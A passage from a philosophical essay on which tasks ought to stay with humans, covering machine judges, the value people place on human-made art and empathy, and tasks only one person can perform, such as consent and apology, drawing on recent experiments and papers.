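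*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) calls this a deontic reason, meaning that it rests on duty rather than results, so it would still apply if machines produced better results in every way. The paper adds that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. The philosopher John Tasioulas makes a related argument from solidarity. He thinks that when one human judges another, the fact that both are rational beings creates a bond between them, which would be missing if a machine reached the same verdict.

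Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role reversal is only a means to other ends, and that machine judges might achieve those ends without it even if human judges need it. Suppose the aim is to stop judges from being harsh in ways they will never suffer themselves. A machine that had no interests of its own and had been tested for harshness might meet that aim even though it would never be tried itself.

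Defenders of role reversal can reply that judgment by an equal matters in itself, but they then have to explain why it matters enough to justify extra wrongful convictions. Mercy doesn't settle the question, because a machine could shorten sentences in the same cases where a merciful judge would. The defendant would leave prison on the same day either way, even if a shorter sentence counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who might have needed mercy too. Huq also points out that mercy is discretionary. Nobody is entitled to it, so it is a poor basis for a right to a human judge.

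### Rule by fellow citizens

A third argument is about who has the authority to decide, whether or not they can be punished or put on trial:

1. In a democracy, the power to rule people is legitimate only if it belongs to the citizens themselves.
2. A machine is not a citizen.
3. So a machine cannot legitimately rule citizens, however wisely it does so.

On this argument, Diella's avatar was wrong to ask for judgment by function rather than origin, however well Diella did the job.

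Citizens often let others decide for them. Voters don't elect the central bankers who set interest rates, and several Pacific island countries appoint foreign citizens as judges. These arrangements seem legitimate because the citizens' representatives set them up and can end them. If so, citizens could authorise a machine to decide in the same way, even though it isn't a citizen.

This objection works only while citizens can take the power back. A parliament that let a machine award public contracts could later replace the machine. But if the machine also decided who could vote, or whether anyone could switch it off, the citizens would no longer rule themselves, even if the machine governed them well. The argument for leaving decisions to people is therefore much stronger for elections and constitutional changes than for parking fines. It also applies to choosing the values that a very capable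 AI should follow. Susskind notes that most researchers working on this problem assume that people ought to make that choice.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid important decisions made only by a machine. Huq looked for a moral justification for a general right of this kind but found none.

He first argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do, and that letting people overrule them can make the results worse. In two studies, probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made the predictions less accurate overall. He also cites a simpler case, federal sentencing in the United States, where judges had to follow a set of guidelines until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling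 in some districts, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

Huq also doubts that a human decision shows more respect for the person concerned. An overworked official may rush through a case, take a dislike to the applicant or discuss the applicant's failings in public. Some people might find an impersonal machine less humiliating.

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly failed her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to count against Huq, who accepts that it is troubling but thinks a right to human review should be judged by its effect on everyone. Reviewers would miss some mistakes like Taylor's and approve some applications that the machine had correctly refused. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision",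 which would mean fixing the background check.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), Cary Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that the existing right to a human decision has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, but wants the law to protect human agency in other ways.

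Huq's arguments work better against a general right to a human decision than against keeping human jurors. He was writing about systems that learn from large numbers of similar past cases, and he excluded many questions that courts settle at trial. Most of his evidence is about predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, rather than findings of guilt. He is unconvinced by the view that the law can demand obedience only if people take part in its decisions as equal citizens, but he also admits that he may not have a complete answer to it.

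### How good the machine would have to be

Susskind proposes a way to tell which moral limits on using machines will last. If an argument for a limit gives any weight to outcomes, he thinks there must be some level of technology at which the machine's results outweigh everything else. An argument based purely on process holds however much machines improve, but anyone who accepts it must also accept worse results than a machine could achieve.

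Sentencing shows how this works. Suppose that human judges pass seriously wrong sentences in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and that people agree on which sentences are wrong. Agreement may be hard to get, since it depends on what punishment is for. Let h be the human error rate, m the machine's error rate, and v the value of having a human decide one case, measured in wrong sentences. A human judge is then the better choice if

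v > h − m

Asha sets v at 0.05, so to her, 1,000 human decisions are worth 50 wrong sentences. Bruno sets it at 0.12, which makes them worth 120. Clara thinks a human must decide, whatever the results. The figures are invented.

| Machine's wrong sentences per 1,000 | Fewer than human judges | Asha chooses | Bruno chooses | Clara chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −20 | Human | Human | Human |
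| 80 | 20 | Human | Human | Human |
| 20 | 80 | Machine | Human | Human |
| 0 | 100 | Machine | Human | Human |

Asha changes her mind once the machine makes fewer than 50 mistakes. Bruno also gives weight to outcomes, but he never changes his mind, because even a perfect machine can prevent only 100 wrong sentences. Susskind's claim therefore holds only if results can improve enough to outweigh the value of a human decision. Susskind could reply that a machine might also shorten the wait for a trial or reduce crime, and that these benefits could persuade Bruno.

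Clara's position is consistent, but if the machine were perfect, she would be choosing 100 avoidable wrong sentences in every 1,000 cases. She could let each defendant choose between a human and a machine. That would make sense if human judgment is for the defendant's benefit, but not if citizens have a duty to judge one another, because a defendant can't release everyone else from that duty.

Another compromise is to have the machine recommend a sentence and a human judge make the final decision. Suppose the machine recommends the wrong sentence in 20 of 1,000 cases, and the judge changes 50 recommendations, correcting 10 mistakes but making 40 new ones. That leaves 50 wrong sentences, half as many as human judges would pass alone but 30 more than if the judge had accepted every recommendation. Accepting every recommendation would avoid those 30 extra mistakes, but the judge would then hardly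 be deciding the cases.

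## Tasks valued because a person does them

Few people think it would be wrong for a machine to knit a jumper, but some will pay more for one that a person knitted. Susskind treats this as a preference and gives three kinds of reason for it. People may care how a work came to exist (aesthetic reasons), how far someone pushed human limits (achievement reasons), or whether the person who comforts them feels anything for them (empathy reasons).

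All of these make provenance part of the score, but that isn't enough to make a task human-only. Suppose that a buyer scores a jumper by

v = q + p

where q is its quality and p is a bonus for human origin. If p is 2, a person's jumper of quality 6 ties with a machine's of quality 8 and loses to a machine's of quality 9. The person has a two-point start, which a good enough machine can overcome. The task is human-only if no gain in quality can make up for p, or if what the buyer wants is by definition a jumper that a person knitted.

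### Art as something a person did

The philosopher Denis Dutton defended caring about a work's origins in his 1979 essay "Artistic Crimes". He argued that every work of art is a performance, in which someone solves problems using particular materials within particular limits. A listener might admire the fast playing on a piano record and then learn that an engineer had sped up the tape. The record sounds the same as before, but nobody played that fast. Dutton thought that forged paintings deceive us in the same way, by misrepresenting what the painter achieved.

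This is a good reason to want the truth about how a work was made, but a weaker reason to want a human maker. Someone who knows that a program composed a piece can admire what the program, or the people who built it, did. They would be mistaken only if they credited the piece to a human composer. They can also still enjoy the piano record for its sound.

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program would have to wander the world and know loneliness, grief and despair before it could produce music as Bach and Chopin did. Listeners can test this prediction by judging music without knowing who composed it. But a listener might accept that a program can write equally moving music and still want to hear from someone who has been lonely. A blind test can't measure whether music meets that wish, because the wish is about the composer's life.

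In a 1930s essay, the critic Walter Benjamin called the special quality of an original work its "aura". A painting has existed in one place at a time and has its own history, which a photograph of it does not share. Benjamin thought mass reproduction destroys the aura, which he did not entirely regret because it also freed art from ritual. But an object with its own history can have an aura in this sense even if a machine made it. In 2018 Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, and the portrait's place in history as an early AI picture was surely part of its appeal.

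Christie's later held an auction devoted to AI art, which raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). A work by Refik Anadol, who had shown at the World Economic Forum in Davos, sold for the highest price, $277,200. So some collectors pay well for art that a machine helped to make. But the works were by named artists who used AI, so the sale is weak evidence that anyone would pay as much for a picture made without a human artist.

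### Difficulty, games and human limits

In her 2015 book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford describes an achievement as a difficult process that leads, through the performer's competence, to some result. She defines difficulty in terms of effort, so playing a simple piano piece can be an achievement for a beginner who struggles through it but not for a concert pianist who plays it absent-mindedly. On this view, a program that produced a result without effort would not have achieved anything, even if the result were brilliant and useful.

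Games are an extreme case because the players make things difficult on purpose. In his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts a rule against this because without the rule there would be no golf. A more efficient way to reach the goal is therefore not an improvement on playing the game.

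Chess fits this account well. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments would survive if people thought the best player was a machine. He hoped that a person working with a program could beat a program alone, but that hope faded as programs improved. A free program on a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022. The pandemic and a popular television series contributed a lot to that growth, so it can't be credited to machines, but people clearly didn't give up chess because machines played it better. Programs also play one another in championships, at a higher standard than any human event, but few people follow them.

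People can be interested in a performer's limits even when the performer isn't human. They bet on horses although cars are faster, and they compare each horse with other horses. A chess fan who prefers human games is similarly comparing people with other people. A human chess title is therefore safe from machines in the same way as a win in a human marathon.

Decompiling old video games, a hobby that volunteers valued partly for the work itself, has fared worse. Decompilation means rebuilding a program's source code from the finished program, and teams of enthusiasts used to spend years on a single game. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it. The task suits AI agents because they can check the result automatically against the original game, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). On October 15 the hobby site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said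 AI had broken the community side of the work, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

Suits's definition may explain why the two cases turned out differently. Chess players had always accepted artificial obstacles, and competitive chess already banned outside help. The volunteers' obstacles used to be necessary because there was no quicker way to get the source code. Once AI provided one, doing the work by hand became a choice. To carry on as before, the volunteers would have had to agree to ban AI and treat decompilation as a game, even though other people wanted the code and could now get it without them.

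People still knit and sail for pleasure, long after factories and engines made both unnecessary. Enthusiasts can still decompile games by hand too, but they lose the sense that others are waiting for the result. Suits foresaw this difficulty at the end of his book, where he imagines a utopia in which nobody needs to work and people build houses or do science only as games. He feared that many of them would find life pointless unless they could believe they were doing something useful.

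### Being comforted by someone who feels

Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. He thinks machines have become very good at the first and have made no progress on the second. A machine may give a dying man good advice about pain relief, but if he wants someone to be moved by what is happening to him, a machine that feels nothing cannot give him that, however sympathetic its words.

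Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people see AI as unable to feel, care or invest emotionally in a relationship, and that these abilities make support effective. If so, the same words should comfort people less when they believe a machine wrote them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people value empathy more when they believe it comes from a person. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The researchers chose at random which participants to tell this, so differences in the quality of the replies can't explain the result.

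In the first study, the label changed empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 60 percent chance that a randomly chosen participant who thought the author was human would give a higher rating than one who thought it was an AI. The chance would be 50 percent if the label had no effect. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, Zhao (2025) repeated the study at Stanford with a newer model and 272 participants and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47 standard deviations.

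Zhao also asked separately about different sides of empathy. The label clearly affected whether people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but its effect on whether they felt understood was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the effect came mainly from replies that stressed shared feelings and care. As Susskind's distinction would predict, people seem willing to believe that a machine understands them but less willing to believe that it feels for them.

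### The same story or picture under another name

Labels affect judgments of art and writing too. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated paintings lower for beauty, profundity and worth when researchers said AI had made them, even when participants said they could not tell AI paintings from human ones. Other studies found similar effects for music and news headlines, and in brain responses to paintings. When people rated a picture without knowing its maker and then learned that AI had made it, their ratings fell. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* describes work by Alwin de Rooij suggesting that the bias extends to how people see colour and brightness.

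In 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) on creative writing, participants marked down texts labelled as AI-generated, according to Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*. Dolan (2026) calls this bias "incredibly difficult to overcome" in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

A preference for human work doesn't always make people willing to pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the start of the same short story and told them either that a person or that AI had written it. Those who thought AI had written it judged it more harshly, but they were about as willing as the others to pay money or do extra work to read the ending. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, quotes the two researchers' conclusion that many consumers seem "unwilling to put their money where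 their beliefs are".

The size of the effect also depends on whether people see human and AI work together. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports six experiments with 2,965 people. According to Columbia Business School, half the pictures were lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, and half were AI imitations that people could not reliably tell apart from them. In one exercise, participants valued pictures labelled as AI 62 percent lower. But the human label raised a picture's value only when people could compare it with an AI-labelled picture, and the paper reports a weaker effect when people judged one work at a time. People may therefore care about human origin mostly when something reminds them of AI art.

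### When a machine's words are better

All these experiments hold quality fixed, so they measure the bonus p but not whether machines can overcome it. Testing that requires varying both the real author and the label. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, using replies to people who had described a difficult situation in their lives. AI-written replies scored higher than human-written ones on every measure, including how well people felt understood and how connected they felt to the writer. However, labelling a reply as AI lowered its score, whoever had written it.

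In the comparison with crisis volunteers described earlier, onlookers preferred the machine's replies even when they were labeled, so its lead in quality outweighed the bonus they gave replies labeled human. But those experiments did not let people choose whom to turn to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine misfortunes, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, participants could take a reply from a "human" pile or an "AI" pile, and the labels were true.

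| Participants | Chose the human pile | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 152 people recruited online | 57% | 0.9 |
| 196 students | 58% | 0.8 |
| 195 students, with specially selected human replies | 62% | 0.2 |

People chose human replies more often but rated AI replies higher, with the lead measured in points on a seven-point scale. The human replies in the first two studies came from five undergraduate research assistants, which helps explain why the gap nearly closed when Wenger and colleagues used the human replies from the comparison with crisis volunteers.

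Whether the machine did better therefore depends on the success criterion. The machine was better at writing replies that comforted their readers, but people preferred to turn to a person, although a share of 57 percent is a mild preference. Participants often passed over the reply they would have liked more, which isn't a mistake if they wanted to hear from another person.

People also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. Effort is one of the usual explanations for the human bonus, and *Beauty Is Human* lists it alongside an authentic connection to a maker. If readers judge effort from the text, an AI that writes long, attentive messages can appear to have tried harder than a person who made a real effort.

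### What the only copy of a print is worth

People may value a human-made object partly because others can't have it. Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas tested this in *Art and the Machine* (2026), in which people bid real money for art prints. The prints' descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints and 21 percent to that of AI-made ones.

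Imas later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the larger edition was 500 copies and that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. The essay's figure, a gain of 21 percent, is more exact, and the two accounts would be consistent if that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Imas's explanation is that bidders think anyone could reproduce AI work, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies. If that is right, part of the human bonus is a bonus for scarcity, which AI work could also earn. For example, if a company proved that it had deleted a model after the model made a single picture, that picture would be as unrepeatable as one by a dead painter. But it would not give the buyer a link to another person, which Imas thinks people also want from the only copy of a print made by a person.

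*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites Mandel and Imas's finding that even minimal AI involvement lowered bids disproportionately, as if it had contaminated the work. This is hard to reconcile with a survey in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, where most people disliked AI art but were open to it if an artist had closely guided the program. The bidders had money at stake, so their behaviour is probably the better guide to what people will pay for. But Abel and Johnson's readers were more tolerant of AI in their spending than in their stated opinions, so spending doesn't consistently show more aversion to AI than opinions do, or less.

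### Whether the preference would last

Susskind doubts that many people's taste for human work is lexicographic, meaning that they would choose it over any alternative, however good. In the jumper formula, p would then be larger than any possible difference in q. He thinks it unlikely that people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better a machine's diagnoses became. The history of manufacturing supports his view. Imas notes that machine-made shirts and chairs displaced handmade ones because they met the same need at a tiny fraction of the price. Most buyers presumably didn't value handwork enough to pay the higher price.

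Imas replies that those buyers were poor by today's standards, and that richer people spend more on things whose value depends on who provides them. That may be true, and it affects how large a market for human work could become. But this argument is about what people can afford, and it doesn't show that they would choose a human however much better the machine was. A rich person can also prefer an excellent machine to a mediocre human.

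These tastes can also change. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. So a third of them were willing to try a companion that wasn't human. But about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can have given up human company. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though a survey like this can't show whether lonely people seek out AI or AI makes people lonelier.

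Youth alone doesn't seem to weaken the preference. In Wenger and colleagues' research, 16 percent of the first student group picked the AI pile most of the time, compared with 25 percent of the people recruited online. The students were 19 on average, and the people recruited online were 37.

Familiarity could even strengthen the preference. A researcher who studies how people respond to art said in Scientific American that people become less comfortable with AI art as they learn more about its training data and how it works. Her team found no automatic bias against it, which suggests that people learn to object. An objection learned from news about copyright disputes might fade if the disputes were settled fairly. Susskind also imagines listeners with the opposite taste, who are in awe of a piece because a machine distilled it from the experience of everyone who ever wrote anything down,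 which no single composer could do.

### Proving that a person did it

Anyone who pays for something because a person made it can be cheated. In the years before her death in 2006, the British pianist Joyce Hatto became famous for a huge series of recordings that she had supposedly made while seriously ill. In 2007 a listener put her disc of Liszt studies into a computer, and the software identified it as a recording by another pianist, László Simon. Her husband later admitted that he had issued other people's recordings under her name. The playing was as good as ever, but Hatto had not done the playing that critics admired her for, which is almost exactly the situation Dutton had imagined.

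Rubin and colleagues' experiments depended on a similar deception. Participants who believed a false label felt more supported, so a company that passed off its chatbot as a person could, for a while, provide much of what its customers wanted. The chatbot would succeed if the task is to make customers believe that a human cares about them, which is a resemblance task like Turing's game. But if the task is to provide a human who actually cares, the chatbot would fail even if nobody ever found out.

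The deception may get harder to sustain as people grow suspicious. In the same experiments, the more participants suspected a "human" writer of using AI, the less empathy they saw in the reply. A friend who writes a thoughtful letter without help may also get less credit for it than they would have ten years ago, because the reader can't be sure they wrote it themselves.

McGurk and Khachaturov therefore expect a demand for proof. The best-known technical tool is Content Credentials, which attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, showing how it was made and edited and whether AI was used. Such a record can't establish how much of the thinking was a person's. If someone typed out a chatbot's story, the record would correctly show that a person had typed it. Software that tries to detect AI writing from the text alone is no substitute, because its reliability is still disputed.

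McGurk and Khachaturov propose instead that certificates describe how people took part in the work, such as who made the final judgment, who is liable for mistakes and which stages a machine carried out. A simple label of "human" or "AI" would mislead when work mixes the two. But checking such claims could mean recording everything a worker does, and they warn that a system of proof could turn into surveillance. They expect buyers to rely first on makers they know personally and to turn to certifying bodies as imitations improve.

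Live performance is easier to verify as human work. Chess organisers can search players for electronic devices and delay the broadcast of moves so that nobody outside can help in time. A player caught using a hidden phone earns nothing for a strong move, even though the move is just as good. Similar checks aren't possible for a novel written alone over three years. If proof becomes important, people may come to value human work more when they can watch it happen.

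### If a machine could feel

If people want a human to comfort them because humans feel empathy, a machine that really felt sorrow when told about a death would meet that need better than an exhausted counsellor who said the right words and felt nothing. People would then want a comforter who feels, and would have asked for a human only because humans were the obvious candidates.

It would be very hard to know whether a machine had feelings. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model that says it is sad gives little evidence that it is. We infer other people's feelings partly from how similar their bodies and behaviour are to ours, and a machine is less similar. Even if a machine did come to have feelings, it might therefore be a long time before machines could satisfy people who want sympathy that is really felt.

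Some philosophers think recipients' beliefs should not decide the matter. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) points out that a mother's empathy is valuable to her child whether or not the child thinks it genuine, and that therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. The essay says that Anat Perry, who led the research by Rubin and colleagues, merely assumes that only human activities have value for humans. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the label experiments, which measure people's beliefs about machines rather than what machines are like. But the mother in the example does feel for her child, so applying the argument to a chatbot would require showing either that it feels something too or that its replies do people good without any feeling behind them.

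A machine with feelings would make less difference to the achievement reason. It might struggle with a problem, and solving it would then be an achievement in something like Bradford's sense. People might follow its career as they follow a racehorse's. But they would still learn nothing from its success about how far a human being can go, which is what some spectators watch to find out.

Empathy can also require shared experience. A man who has lost a child may want to talk to another bereaved parent. A machine that felt sorrow but had never had a child could not meet that need, and neither could most people.

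## Tasks that only one particular individual can perform

Maria is about to have an operation, and the surgeon needs her consent. A machine can't give it, and neither can her brother, however well he knows her. Consenting is an individual-bound task, meaning that only one particular person can perform it.

| Maria's task | What happens if her brother does it instead | Why it has to be Maria |
|---|---|---|
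| Consenting to her operation | The surgeon still has no permission | She has authority over her own body |
| Keeping her promise to visit an aunt | The aunt gets a visitor, but Maria has broken her promise | She made the promise |
| Apologising for insulting a colleague | The colleague gets sympathy from someone who did nothing wrong | She insulted him |
| Getting fit | Her brother gets fitter | The change has to happen in her body |
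| Understanding a proof | Her brother understands it | The change has to happen in her mind |

Consent depends on Maria's authority, promises and apologies depend on something she did, and fitness and understanding depend on a change in her.

Whether only one person can perform a task can depend on how the task is worded. Only Maria can consent to Maria's operation, but most adults can consent to their own. If the task is to consent to Maria's operation, her brother can't do it any more than a machine can, so the machine's failure isn't evidence that people in general are better at anything. A general argument that no agent can outperform humans at everything starts from tasks that name one person in this way.

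### Consent and authority

If Maria's brother signed the consent form for her operation, the surgeon could operate with the same skill, but Maria would not have consented. In J. L. Austin's terms, her brother's signature would "misfire", meaning that it would not count as her consent.

But authority can pass from one person to another. Parents consent for small children, and Maria can appoint her brother to decide for her if she falls into a coma. Perhaps she could one day appoint a machine. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that there is already a proposal to let an "autonomy algorithm" decide for patients who have no legal representative.

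Maria has the right to choose between surgery and tablets, whether or not she is an expert on herself. People are often bad at predicting what they will want later, and a machine might predict better than she can which treatment she will be glad of in a year. That raises the question of whether a good enough prediction could replace her choice.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Doctors already have to rely on predictions when a patient can't decide. Funer and Hempeler say that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when important decisions are needed. Someone else, often a relative, then tries to choose as the patient would have. In studies using imaginary cases, these stand-ins were wrong about the patient's choice about a third of the time.

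In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program that would predict a patient's choice from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age, religion and education. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggested a more personal version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's medical records and own writing, such as emails and blog posts.

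The evidence so far is promising but thin. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), which defends the proposal, cites an early prototype built with a different method. Its accuracy reached 70.6 percent at best, which is about as good as relatives or slightly better. The paper also cites a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people after long interviews and reached "about 85%" on survey questions. This means that the models matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the models would have got 68 percent right. The 85 percent figure is therefore not directly comparable with the relatives' two-thirds, and the questions were not about medical treatment.

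Accuracy is also hard to check in the cases that matter most, because an unconscious patient can't say whether the prediction was right. Researchers instead test predictors on healthy people who say what they would want in hypothetical situations.

But suppose a predictor was never wrong, and it predicted that Maria, who is awake and still deciding, would agree to her operation. If the surgeon went ahead without waiting for her answer, Maria would get the treatment she was going to choose, but she would not have consented to it. Similarly, someone who knows for certain that a neighbour will sell them his house next week doesn't own it yet.

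Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for preferring a patient's own written instructions to a prediction of what the patient would want. The first is that instructions are better evidence of the patient's wishes, which would no longer be true if predictions were perfect. The second, which would still hold, is that writing the instructions is itself a decision by the patient, and not only evidence of what the patient would have decided. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that such instructions are "performative, not merely evidentiary".

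In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) goes further and denies that acting on a prediction respects the autonomy of a patient who can no longer decide. He argues that if it did, doctors could also deceive patients who can decide, for instance by secretly giving a woman a placebo because she would probably have approved. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that this doesn't follow, because a patient who can decide has a current choice that takes priority over any prediction. When a patient can no longer choose, they think that following her earlier values respects her more than following someone else's view of what is good for her.

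Both sides therefore agree that a prediction can't replace the choice of someone who is able to choose. The predictor's defenders don't want it to forecast exactly what the patient would choose. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues discuss a patient so afraid of needles that he would have refused a drip. They think the predictor should recommend the drip, based on his deeper values rather than his fear. But if he were awake and competent, his refusal would stand, even if it went against everything he cared about. His right to decide includes the right to decide badly, and no predictor, however accurate, could exercise that right for him.

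Once a patient can't decide, the alternative to a machine is her relatives, who can't exercise her autonomy either. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, points out that anyone who rejects predictors because only the patient can exercise her autonomy should think a relative's decision equally pointless. Predicting what Maria would have wanted is an output-based task, and a machine may well become better at it than her whole family.

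A machine can also do most of the work of writing Maria's instructions while she is still well. One suggestion is that the predictor draft them and she then correct and approve the draft. Even if the draft is so good that she changes nothing, it becomes her decision only when she approves it.

### Promises and apologies

Whether someone else can fulfil Maria's promise depends on what she promised. If she promised that a friend would have his £100 back by Friday, her brother can pay it for her. But if she promised to visit her aunt, she can't fulfil the promise by sending her brother or a robot. Even if the aunt would prefer the brother's company, Maria still owes her a visit unless the aunt releases her from the promise.

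Apologising means accepting responsibility for a wrong, so an apology fails if the speaker isn't responsible. If Maria insults someone, her brother can say he is sorry about it, but he can't take it back. A chatbot could write a much better apology than Maria could, but if she meant what it had written and sent it, she would be the one apologising, because she is responsible for the insult.

Official apologies look like an exception because the person apologising may not have committed the wrong. In 2010 the British prime minister David Cameron apologised for British soldiers' killing of unarmed civilians in Northern Ireland on Bloody Sunday in 1972, when Cameron was five years old. He could apologise because he spoke for the state, which was responsible and still existed. A bystander who read out the same speech would not have been apologising.

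The restriction applies to people as well as machines. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the company that used it can apologise for relying on it. Today's agents probably can't be responsible for anything, but if one were responsible for deleting the files, no human could apologise for that in its place.

A brain emulation is a harder case. Suppose someone copies Maria's brain a week after the insult, and the copy remembers the insult and is ashamed of it. The copy can apologise only if Maria's past actions are also its own, and philosophers disagree about whether they are. If Maria's actions are also the copy's, both of them can apologise, so the task is no longer limited to one individual. Otherwise, an agent can remember a wrong and regret it without being able to apologise for it.

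### Getting fit and understanding a proof

A law could let Maria's brother consent on her behalf, but no law could let him get fit for her, because doing her press-ups would build his muscles instead of hers.

The change has to happen in Maria, but she need not cause it. A drug or a device that stimulated her muscles might make her fitter than her own training would. A machine could therefore be better than Maria at making her fit, but if the task is for Maria to become fit, only she can do it, even if she sleeps through the whole treatment.

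Understanding is similar. A machine can find a proof, check it and perhaps explain it better than any professor, but it can't understand the proof for a student. An engineer who only needs to know that a method works can rely on a checked result. Someone who hopes to build on the ideas has to understand them herself.

### Authors who have to explain their papers

Theoretical computer scientists have recently made this kind of understanding part of how they judge research. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, requires each submission for its 2027 meeting to include a video in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it.

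According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a listed author must give the talk on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The criterion therefore depends partly on who performs the task. If two people submitted the same correct proof and only one could explain it, the conference could accept that person's submission and reject the other's. STOC's call for papers also requires all authors to be human, so a machine would be ineligible even if it explained the proof perfectly.

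Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC began asking authors for videos in 2020 because of the pandemic. Their purpose has since changed. A good paper used to be evidence both that the result was right and that its authors understood it, since few people could have written it otherwise. AI has made a good paper much weaker evidence of understanding, so the committee now asks for videos as separate evidence.

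Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, so a sceptic could not fairly say that the field stopped valuing proofs once machines could prove theorems. The committee also has a practical reason for the rule, because people come to a conference to learn about new work and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is little use to them. This reason would not exclude a machine that answered questions well.

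The video is an imperfect test, because an author could rehearse a script that AI had written, and viewers of a recording can't ask questions. Live questioning would be stricter but hard to arrange for 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as the conference received in each of the previous two years. The committee describes its new rules as experiments.

Progress in AI may lead people in other fields to judge more tasks by who performs them. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges mathematicians to decide which activities they want to encourage as AI improves, and to give people jobs and awards for those activities. Mathematics would become an example if mathematicians chose to reward understanding and explanation.

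### The sentence that Lucas cannot assert

Only Maria can give Maria's consent, but there is an example from logic of the reverse, a task that everyone except one person can perform. The example comes from a dispute about whether the mind is a machine.

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the human mind is not a machine. He relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent system S that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, then G would be false. So, if S is sound, it can't prove G, and G is true. Lucas treated a machine as a formal system and argued that people can see that its G is true although the machine can't prove it. He concluded that minds are better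 than machines in this one respect, and therefore different, but not that they are better in general.

C. H. Whiteley called this "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in his reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). His counterexample, in one common wording, is the following sentence, which I will label W here only for convenience:

W: Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

W is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert W." A person who asserts something implies that they can assert it without contradicting themselves. So if Lucas asserts W, he implies that he can consistently assert it while also asserting that he can't. This is a contradiction, so W is true because he cannot consistently assert it.

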